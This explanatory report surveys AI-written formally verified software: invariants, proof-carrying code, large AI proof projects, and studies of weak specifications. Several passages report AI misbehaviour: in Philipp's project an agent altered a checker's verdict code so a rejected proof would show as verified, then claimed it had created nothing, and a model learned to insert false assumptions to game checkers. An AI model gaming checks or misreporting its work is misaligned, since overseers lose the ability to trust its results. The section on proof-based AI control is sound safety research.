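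The original program handled only immediate transfers and had 106 lines. Farchi then added scheduled and recurring transfers, which brought it to 265 lines. The invariant stayed the same and the proof hardly changed, because scheduling a transfer moves no money, and a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer once it falls due. The total stayed constant at every checked stage of every run.

This extension suited the invariant unusually well. If Farchi had added interest or fees, the total across the accounts would have changed and the invariant would have needed rewriting. The study is also weak evidence about programs too large to read, because a person could read the longer of its programs in 40 minutes at the rate of 400 lines an hour assumed earlier.

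ChatGPT proved a theorem about the specification, but nobody proved that the Python program follows the specification. The only evidence that it does came from the simulation runs. A check may never fail just because the runs never include a dangerous case, so Farchi asked ChatGPT what the runs would need to include. It listed five requirements, such as both successful and refused transfers of each type, and the runs met all five according to another generated program.

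That list omits transfers from an account to itself. The specification allows these, but the proof assumes that the two accounts are different. The omission probably did no harm. If the simulation picked both accounts at random, as the prompt specified, about one in six transfers would have been from an account to itself, and the check on the total would have exposed code that mishandled them.

ChatGPT made a more serious omission when it wrote formal descriptions of the interfaces. It left out the requirement that users pay only from their own accounts. One customer could have spent another's money, and the total would still have been correct. The proof did not reveal the problem because it did not cover ownership. Farchi found it by reviewing the interface description, which is much shorter than the code. Such reviews may get harder as specifications grow, because Farchi also found that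 ChatGPT sometimes silently dropped parts of specifications longer than a few pages.

### A change across 189 files

Abenhaïm's change to a coding agent, described earlier, removed the invariant that a panel stays open while the AI works. Any code that relied on this invariant might now be wrong, much as the new permission in seL4 undermined proofs elsewhere in the kernel.

The agent wrote a 55-page specification as its plan and made about 85 corrections to it before writing any code. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent rechecked the code against it until two passes in a row found no problems. Nobody ran the program before that point. The work took three days and cost $2,430 in AI usage. The project's existing tests also passed, although they were written before the new behaviour existed.

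Abenhaïm only skimmed the first version of the specification, so the main human contribution was to describe the intended result: a user who reopens a panel should see what they would have seen if it had stayed open. That could be written as an invariant, which is that the text in an open panel is always the text generated so far, with each piece appearing once and in order. A program could check this continuously, and engineers could try to prove that opening a panel, closing it and generating text all preserve it.

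The agent made repeated comparisons rather than an induction of that kind, so it could not show that the rule holds in every reachable state. The result is still impressive for a change that Abenhaïm thought would normally require a rewrite, but it is better evidence for the value of repeated checking by an AI than for the value of invariants.

### A million lines in fixed layers

OpenAI's project used the most explicit rules of the three, though they were mostly about how the code is organised. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that a team of three engineers, later seven, built over five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced about a million lines, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. The engineers could review the changes but did not have to, and they passed almost all reviewing to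 other agents.

The team divided each area of the product into six layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and allowed dependencies between layers in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as login, had to enter through a single interface. The code also had to check the shape of data where it enters the system, so that code further in could rely on it. Automatic checks enforced these rules and others, such as those on file size and naming. When code failed a check, the error message included instructions for the agent to fix it. Codex also wrote the checks, so the trusted base includes code written by an AI.

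These rules alone did not keep the code tidy. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". Later they wrote down more rules and had agents regularly look for violations. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how well such a system's structure will hold up over years.

Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, raises a more basic objection in *Harness Engineering*, published on the software writer Martin Fowler's website. Böckeler observes that the measures all concern internal quality and maintainability, and finds no account of how the team verified what the product does. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain large programs.

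In the ledger example, a rule about layers could stop the code for a payment screen from writing directly to the balances, and an induction over the permitted operations depends on that kind of restriction. But the rule would also allow a transfer routine that sends A's 30 to B. OpenAI's team had some checks on behaviour, since Codex could run the product, reproduce a reported bug and record videos before and after a fix. However, Lopopolo gives no fault rates, so readers cannot tell how often the product behaved incorrectly even though its code followed every rule.

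## Can the AI prove its own code correct?

The proof in Farchi's banking study covered the specification but not the Python program. Formal verification requires a proof about the program itself, which used to take people years to write. An AI can now write the program and the proof together, and a small piece of software can check the proof regardless of its source.

### Sending the proof along with the program

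The computer scientist George Necula proposed this arrangement in 1997 and named it proof-carrying code. It has four steps:

1. The user states a rule that programs must obey, such as never writing outside a given block of memory.
2. The producer sends a program and a proof.
3. The user's computer reads the program and works out the exact mathematical statement that must be true for that program to obey the rule.
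4. A checker goes through the proof line by line. The program runs only if the proof establishes that statement.

Because of step 3, a producer gains nothing by sending a valid proof of something irrelevant. If someone alters the program in transit, the required statement usually changes too, and the old proof fails. If the old proof still works, the altered program still obeys the rule.

Linux, for example, lets users load small "BPF" programs into its kernel, which first analyses them for safety. The analysis is fairly crude and rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up n bytes. The second starts at byte n and is at most 800 − n bytes long, so it can never run past byte 800. But the kernel tracks the second record's start and length separately. Each could be anything from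 0 to 800, so by its calculation the record could end as late as byte 1,600.

Two recent research systems let the user settle such cases with a proof. The kernel writes down the conditions under which the program would be unsafe, which are that n is between 0 and 800 and that n + (800 − n) is greater than 800. A solver outside the kernel then derives a contradiction in 33 steps, totaling 852 bytes. Twenty steps deal with conversions between number formats, and most of the others show that n + (800 − n) is 800 and that 800 is not greater than 800. Each step names one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it uses, so the checker only has to confirm that the rule gives the stated result. Proofs like this have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

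Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the checker doesn't have to choose any steps. Choosing one of 50 rules at each of 33 steps allows about 10⁵⁶ possible sequences. Real solvers search far more efficiently than blind guessing, but they still explore many dead ends, none of which appear in the finished proof.

The checker's result also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense the model writes, and the model has to try again. The checker also protects against generators that game checks or act adversarially, provided that it has no flaw they can exploit. But a proof covers only the stated rule, which may not be what people meant.

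### Proof as a basis for AI control

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using mathematical proof to control advanced AI. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false statement, and cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs. AI would discover algorithms and turn them into proof-carrying code, and powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. People would control the specifications, with help from AI. Most of the programs would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily.

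Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough, because without one, malicious AIs will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. This seems right for a program that a capable adversary can study and attack without time pressure, but less convincing for all software, since an unproved program may be harmless if its surroundings block its effects. They would presumably want a proof about the surroundings instead.

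The plan works only where people can state formally what they want. This is easier for software than for DNA, because a program is already a formal object. "Never writes outside its memory" is fairly easy to state formally, whereas nobody has a formal definition of a molecule that is safe for humans. But much of what people want from software, such as a payment screen that customers understand, has no formal statement either.

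Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as building a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. A proof of that property would still not stop someone who had stolen the credentials.

### What AI has proved so far

In 2025 most of the evidence came from exercises. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write code that met them, along with a proof that it did. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates are not directly comparable. Dafny also passes much of the proving to an automatic solver, while in Lean the AI has to write more of the proof itself.

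An older benchmark, DafnyBench, removes the invariants and other hints from a verified program, and the AI must restore them. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) clarifies that the 96% counts every program that at least one model solved, and that the best single model reached about 89%. The higher figure may be the better guide in practice, because an organisation can run several models on the same problem and the checker will identify any attempt that worked.

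AI has since written proofs about software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The project avoided the slow work of writing specifications by reusing tests. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the library.

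*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) explains how the project turned a harness into a theorem. The project compiled the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors, adding checks that force a crash if the code misuses memory. Software then combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux to generate the statement to prove: the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB. Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq checked it. Fuzzing could never test all of these inputs, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them.

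When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version. An AI trying to game the checks could abuse this by removing any code that might crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

The project applied this method to 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 225 years of full-time work to read them.

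The theorems establish less than "verified library" suggests, because a harness typically uses its library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up library that reads data in chunks. Suppose 64 bytes are available and a program reads 40, then asks for 40 more. The library should return the remaining 24, but a bug makes it read 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, so the proof that the harness never crashes is correct even though the library still has the bug. Lim and colleagues also wrote broader harnesses for 29 libraries, designed to cover every permitted sequence of calls. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because the sequences can be any length, and the team released them as open challenges.

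The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the materials Anthropic is publishing include specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

Some of the results go beyond proving the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows Python's semantics. OpenNET reports that when the project ran 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one, the results matched 99.95% of the time. The mismatches, about 850 in all, were known edge cases. The proof must therefore concern a written description of Python that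 differs from the standard interpreter in a few places, and testing was needed to measure how often those differences affect the results.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved deeper properties of a single piece of software, the library behind the messaging app Signal, working from its unmodified machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. People guided the AI that wrote the specifications, and other AI agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof on their own. For Signal's users, proofs of these properties are far more informative than a proof that the library never crashes, because a program can leak every message without crashing.

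### What a proof costs now

The usual benchmark is seL4, the operating-system kernel described earlier. It took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of C. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, each line of C took about four and a half hours to verify on average.

Anthropic said its project took a few weeks, and its announcement names 15 people. If all 15 had worked on it full-time for four weeks, that would be a little over one person-year for 239 theorems. That estimate leaves out the computing bill and any earlier work on the models of RISC-V and Linux. The seL4 proof also establishes much more than most of the 239 theorems, which are mainly about not crashing. So the cost has clearly fallen a long way, but we can't calculate by what factor from these two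 projects.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. An AI wrote five software components in Rust, both in the ordinary way and with a specification and proof that it also wrote. All five cost more with verification. Three cost less than 1.4 times as much as the ordinary version, and the largest increase was to 2.9 times. For seL4, building and verifying together cost about 11 times as much as building alone. Hickey's test used one model and three runs per condition, and the specifications may have been much weaker than seL4's. But if the result holds for larger programs, many companies could afford proofs for their most sensitive code.

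### When nobody reads the code or the proofs

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) took the idea of unread code further than Anthropic or DeepMind did. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. AI agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote everything else, including about 87,000 lines of Rust and 45,000 lines of theory and proof. No human reviewed the code or the proofs.

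Verifiers such as Verus turn a program and its specification into many logical queries and pass them to a solver called z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them, meaning that no counterexample exists, Verus accepts the program. Unlike a counterexample, an "unsatisfiable" result comes with no evidence to check, and researchers have found dozens of bugs that made z3 return wrong results. Philipp's agents modified z3 to write out a proof of each "unsatisfiable" result and built checkers for these proofs.

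For most kinds of proof, separate agents wrote two checkers, which different tools then verified. The checkers covered all 3,726 queries from 20 pieces of software, including the checkers themselves. This took about as long as running Verus, so checking a proof is not always much faster than finding one. The 20 pieces were all Philipp's examples or the agents' work, so the success rate on other people's code could be lower.

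Philipp then tested the system by planting defects. The verified checkers rejected all five forged proofs. The scripts that enforced the project's rules did much worse. They stopped agents from changing an approved specification with an editing tool, but not with an ordinary typed command. They also missed an instruction that told Verus to assume something false, from which it can prove anything, because they did not scan that type of file. Philipp had at first asked AI agents to attack the system on their own, but their safety training mostly stopped the attempt. One agent did alter the code that prints a checker's verdict, so that the code could report a rejected proof as verified, and then said in its final report that it had created nothing.

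Philipp fixed these gaps, and the same defects no longer got through, but this is weak evidence that new ones would be stopped. The scripts still run with the same permissions as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

An agent's validator passed its own tests and reported complete success, even though it contained an error that let a false proof through. Reviewing agents examined the underlying theory six times, rejected it four times, and found the error by constructing a counterexample. But nearly all of them ran on the same model as the agent that made the mistake, so they may all miss some errors, especially in the specifications, where no proof checker can help.

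### Where verified software has failed

Software can be wrong despite a valid proof if something in the trusted base is wrong. The proof checker is usually the best-protected part of that base. It is small, and some systems have several. Hickey notes that people have independently re-implemented Lean's kernel, which checks each proof step. A false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of two such kernels to pass both.

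Smaller and less famous checkers have a worse record. Kleppmann assumes that the checker is itself verified, but the one in the Linux research systems was about 5,000 lines of unverified C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. They mark one of the 33 steps in the 800-byte example as unchecked. They also showed that an attacker could forge proofs to get unsafe programs into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, and it runs 1.3 times as fast as the original checker.

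Philipp found similar flaws in three other proof checkers. One of them, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it reads −010 as −8. This can make it accept a "proof" that a solvable formula has no solution.

Such a bug matters more if the AI writing the proofs was trained to get them accepted. An AI that merely makes mistakes would rarely write −010 in exactly the place where it gets a bad proof accepted, but one trained for acceptance might well discover the trick, because each accidental success would earn a reward. Something close to this happened in a research system Philipp cites, whose model learned to insert the same kind of false assumption that Philipp's scripts missed.

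Mistakes can also enter before the solver runs, when the verifier translates a program into queries. Philipp lists three known bugs in the part of Verus that does this translation. Each can make Verus accept a false claim about a program by sending the solver the wrong query. The solver answers that query correctly, so checking the solver more carefully cannot catch the mistake.

A related gap appears when an AI writes a model of a program and proves things about the model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had an AI formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 changes fixing bugs. This was a good way to find errors, but it did not establish that the kit is correct, because the proofs covered only the model.

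One way to close this gap is to prove things about the machine code, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. The trusted base then includes a mathematical model of the processor. RISC-V processors are relatively simple to model, but most laptops and servers use the more complicated x86 design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced what may be the first published proof about a complete Linux program for x86. Engineers test processor models against each other and against real chips. Hickey describes an x86 model whose developers compared it with an older model and, for instructions that comparison could not cover, with real processors. Even a tested model describes a processor that works as designed, so a proof based on it cannot rule out a hardware fault.

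*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three formally verified systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The study found none in the verified protocols themselves.

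In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) used a tool named Csmith to generate random C programs, then compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of it correct. Early on, they found bugs in its unverified parts, but in about six years of processor time they found no case where the verified parts produced wrong code.

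Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing a system is formally verified does not inspire much confidence in its correctness. That doubt is reasonable if nobody states what the proof covers. When someone does, Fonseca's and Yang's results suggest the covered part is very reliable and reviewers should spend their time on the rest. For the Signal library, the trusted specifications and processor model come to about 26,000 lines. One person could read them in 65 hours at the rate assumed earlier, though formal definitions probably take longer than ordinary code.

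### Trusting the compiler

A compiler can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source code, either through a bug or because someone has tampered with it.

Verified compilers protect against bugs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts the verified compiler CompCert among the first major successes in verifying large software. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), and much of the difficulty comes from optimisation, where the compiler rewrites code to make it faster. Hickey proposes leaving optimisation to the AI, which would write fast code and prove it correct. The compiler would then only have to translate each instruction, which would make it much easier to verify. The full design has not been built yet.

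Software built with a verified compiler can be slower. Philipp compared one of the AI-written checkers with an older one whose proof extends to its machine code because it was built with a verified compiler. The AI-written checker was about eight times as fast, but its users have to trust the ordinary Rust compiler. Proving the machine code itself correct avoids this tradeoff, because users no longer have to trust the compiler.

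Reproducible builds protect against tampering on a particular machine. Developers arrange for the same source code and compiler to produce the same program every time, bit for bit. Several people can then build the program separately and compare the results. If someone has broken into one of their machines and altered its output, the copies will differ. In Philipp's project, a separate agent rebuilt programs this way before accepting them. Reproducible builds don't help if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because all the copies will contain the same hidden code.

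David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling can detect a compiler that inserts hidden code into every new version of itself. Suppose people have a compiler's source code and suspect that their working copy contains something extra. They compile the source with an unrelated compiler to get a second working copy. The two copies will differ internally because different compilers produced them, but they should behave identically. If each copy then compiles the compiler's source code, the two results should match bit for bit. They won't match if the suspect copy is inserting hidden code.

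The comparison will miss the tampering if the unrelated compiler inserts the same hidden code. That was very unlikely when separate groups of people wrote the two compilers. It would be more likely if the same AI had written both, so a second compiler older than the AI would be safer.

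## Does the specification say what people meant?

In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote the code and the proofs, but a person still reviewed the specifications. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) defends this division of labour with the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Few people could check the proof, but the theorem is short. If a machine checks the proof, people only have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. Miranda adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, presumably because people stop looking for errors once they have a proof.

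Most software can't be specified as briefly as Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated. *The Specification Spectrum* warns of a "specification inversion", in which a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. People who stopped reading code because there was too much of it might then have the same problem with the specification.

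Experts also leave requirements out of specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from IronFleet, one of the verified distributed systems in which Fonseca's team found bugs. When a network loses a reply, the client sends its request again, so the server has to recognise repeats or it might, for example, make the same payment twice. IronFleet's code did recognise them, but its specification did not require it to, so when Fonseca's team disabled the feature with a small patch, the program still passed verification.

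### The largest number in a list

Suppose someone asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list, and an AI delivers a program that it describes as verified. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this task to separate three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification at all?
3. Does the specification capture what the person wanted?

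The second question matters because a verifier such as Dafny checks a program's result only against the postconditions in the program's text. Suppose the specification file carefully defines "largest", but the program has no postcondition that uses the definition. Dafny would still report success after proving that the program finishes and never reads past the end of the list, without checking that it returns the largest number.

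Now suppose the program has a postcondition that requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that requirement. Given [5, 3, 7], it returns 0, and the proof is valid. The table shows what some other postconditions would allow.

| The result must be | Whole-number results allowed for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|
| not negative | 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| at least as large as every number in the list | 7, 8, 9 and so on |
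| a number in the list | 3, 5 or 7 |
| a number in the list, and at least as large as every other | 7 |

"Not negative" is also too strict for some lists. The largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, which the rule forbids, so a correct program would fail to verify. People usually notice this kind of mistake when they investigate why good code keeps failing. They may never notice a specification that is too weak, because it causes no failures.

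No program can satisfy even the last row's postcondition for an empty list, because an empty list has no largest number. Someone has to decide whether to forbid empty lists or return a special value, and no one can work out by logic which of these the person wanted.

### What "verified" meant in practice

Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a published system in which an AI writes programs in Dafny and other software translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, making ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that used a predicate (a named true-or-false condition) or function from the specification. On two other benchmarks, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of attempts, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had such a postcondition.

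The original system's prompt probably explains much of this gap. Its worked example had no postcondition, only a list of expected results, and the model followed that example. Dafny assumes expected results are true during verification and checks them when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report results from such systems, not the system itself, and they note that their experiment did not isolate the effect of the prompt.

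They also warn that a missing reference does not prove that a proof is empty. A postcondition can state directly that the result is twice the input, without using any definition from the specification file. A program could also refer to a named condition and still have an empty proof, because the condition is always true. About 93% of the HumanEval attempts passed the standard tests, so the code itself was mostly good. But the 99.1% figure didn't show this, because Dafny had hardly checked what the programs computed.

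Their second experiment used their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. The system produced Rust programs for two benchmarks. On the first, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the second. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

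Vempaty and colleagues checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs from the second benchmark that had passed the hidden tests, using examples of right and wrong behaviour. Only 535 of the specifications (41%) passed this check, so most of the programs that seemed correct had a specification that did not match the task. If an AI later rewrote one of these programs and introduced a mistake, the new version might well pass verification too.

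### Writing down what people want

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software is turning informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. Even a simple request like "remove duplicates" is ambiguous. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. An AI will usually pick one meaning without asking.

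Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from partial to complete:

- A test gives one input and the expected output, such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and [1, 3, 4].
- A code contract is a condition that the program checks as it runs, such as "every number in the result appears exactly once in the original list".
- A logical contract can make statements about all possible inputs, and a verifier proves them before the program runs.
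- A domain-specific language is a notation for one kind of task, in which a specification is complete enough for software to generate the program from it.

A system called 3DGen reached the last level for a narrow purpose. Its AI agents translated the written standards for 20 network formats into such a notation, and verified software turned the results into programs that read those formats. This approach suits a domain where people have already written detailed standards.

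For most software, Lahiri recommends starting with tests at the points where an AI is most likely to misunderstand, and adding fuller specifications where reliability matters more. The single test above settles which meaning of "remove duplicates" the user wanted, but doesn't show that the program works on other lists. The code contract covers every list the program runs on, but an empty result would satisfy it. It must also require that every number appearing exactly once in the original appears in the result.

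Partial specifications can still find real bugs. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that an established tool for discovering invariants had missed.

### How well AI writes specifications

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested this skill on 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest website. An AI agent reads a problem in English and writes two formal conditions, one that defines valid inputs and one that defines correct outputs. It doesn't have to write the program, which makes the results easier to interpret. When an AI writes the specification, the code and the proof together, it is often unclear which of them caused a failure (*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, 2026).

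Agarwal and colleagues turn each specification into a runnable program and try it on four kinds of example: valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. They illustrate this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 is too weak, because it also accepts position 3. One that requires each number to be larger than the one before is too strong, because it rejects this list as invalid. (Researchers call such errors unsoundness and incompleteness, but Lahiri uses the two terms the opposite way round from Agarwal and colleagues.)

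Useful bad examples are hard to invent. Many of those in the study came from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs after those programs had passed the official tests.

Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task, and a specification counted as correct only if it handled every example correctly.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
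| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 21.5–25.5% |

Newer models would probably score higher, but they may still make the same kinds of errors. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only with valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%. Nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should but also accepted something they should have rejected. A team that tests a specification only on cases that should pass will miss this kind of error.

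The model could also solve many problems that it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. One reason may be that models are trained on far more Python than formal specifications. When the same model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong.

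### Changing the program to test the specification

Another way to find a weak specification is to change the program and see whether it still verifies. If it does but gives a different result for some valid input, the specification allows both results. At least one is wrong if the task has only one right answer.

Silva and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically. In one example, a program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given limit. The benchmark that supplied the specification had labelled it "strong", but the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is 463 units above the floor, with a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

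The tool can also prove that a specification allows only one result for each input. It calls the program twice on the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that the two results must be equal. The full specification of "largest" passes this test. If *a* and *b* both satisfy it, each is in the list and at least as large as everything else in the list, so they must be equal.

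Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 specifications this way. In one benchmark, an AI had written a strong and a weak specification for each problem. Among the files containing a single program, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People had labelled the other benchmark more accurately, with 20 wrong labels out of 218. In 19 of those, they had called a weak specification strong.

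Weak specifications also occur outside benchmarks. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method to 794 real-world Dafny programs. A manual check of some of the results found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code examined.

This method finds gaps in a specification, but it cannot detect when a specification precisely describes the wrong thing. "Return the smallest number in the list" allows exactly one result for every list that isn't empty, so it would count as strong even if the user had asked for the largest. Some specifications also allow several results on purpose, as seL4's does for scheduling.

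### Asking the user

Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification matches what they wanted, so the practical problem is what to ask them. The TiCoder system generates several programs from the same request, finds inputs for which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no rules out every program that keeps repeated elements, without reading any of them.

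In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. The study was small and the problems were short. Large programs would be harder, because the system would have to generate several versions of each program and find inputs for which those versions give different outputs.

The questions also reveal a misunderstanding only when the candidate programs differ on it. If every candidate implements "remove duplicates" by keeping one copy of each item, they all return the same list, and a user who wanted every copy removed never gets the question. Using several models to write the candidates might help, unless they all make the same mistake.

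### How well people read specifications

Miranda's division of labour depends on people being able to tell a right specification from a wrong one, and experiments suggest that many can't do this reliably.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short Python functions with postconditions written by an AI. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better. One function returned the elements common to two lists, and a faulty postcondition for it rejected the right answer whenever a common element appeared more than once in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that postcondition noticed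 the fault.

Adding an explanation in plain English did not improve programmers' accuracy. Programmers who read explanations that left out part of the condition were less accurate than those who read exact explanations, and more confident than those who had none. AI systems routinely produce incomplete explanations like these.

Each incorrect postcondition in this study rejected some correct result, an error that a verifier or a test would often expose. The study therefore doesn't directly measure how well people spot a specification that is too weak. The programmers did rate how fully each postcondition described its function, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many bugs the postcondition could catch.

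Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested weak specifications more directly by showing 62 people rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did worst when the rules allowed a losing plan, and usually approved those rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

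Translating the formulas into English made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Most participants had no such training and the task was new to all of them, so engineers reading specifications in their own field may do better.

Writing specifications is hard for people too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the alarm eventually sounds". Two groups of students got 47% of the translations wrong, and researchers who already knew the notation got 28% wrong.

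These results favour showing people examples of what a specification allows. Someone who overlooks the weakness in "the result must not be negative" will probably notice it when a tool shows them a verified program that adds no rungs to a ladder with a gap of 463 units. Siu and colleagues also propose showing specifications alongside example runs, and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one, but they tested neither idea.

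### When one AI writes both the specification and the code

If the same AI writes the specification and the program, one misunderstanding can affect both. An AI that wrongly thinks "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy will write that into the specification and the program, then successfully prove that the program meets the specification.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much existing code influences a specification. They gave each of three models 903 faulty C programs, with an English description of what each program should do, and asked for a specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program is wrong. Only about a quarter of the attempts produced a faithful specification. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts (7%), the faulty program passed verification. In 111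 of those, the specification matched the program's mistaken behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the mistake. The models ran without extended reasoning and might have done better with it.

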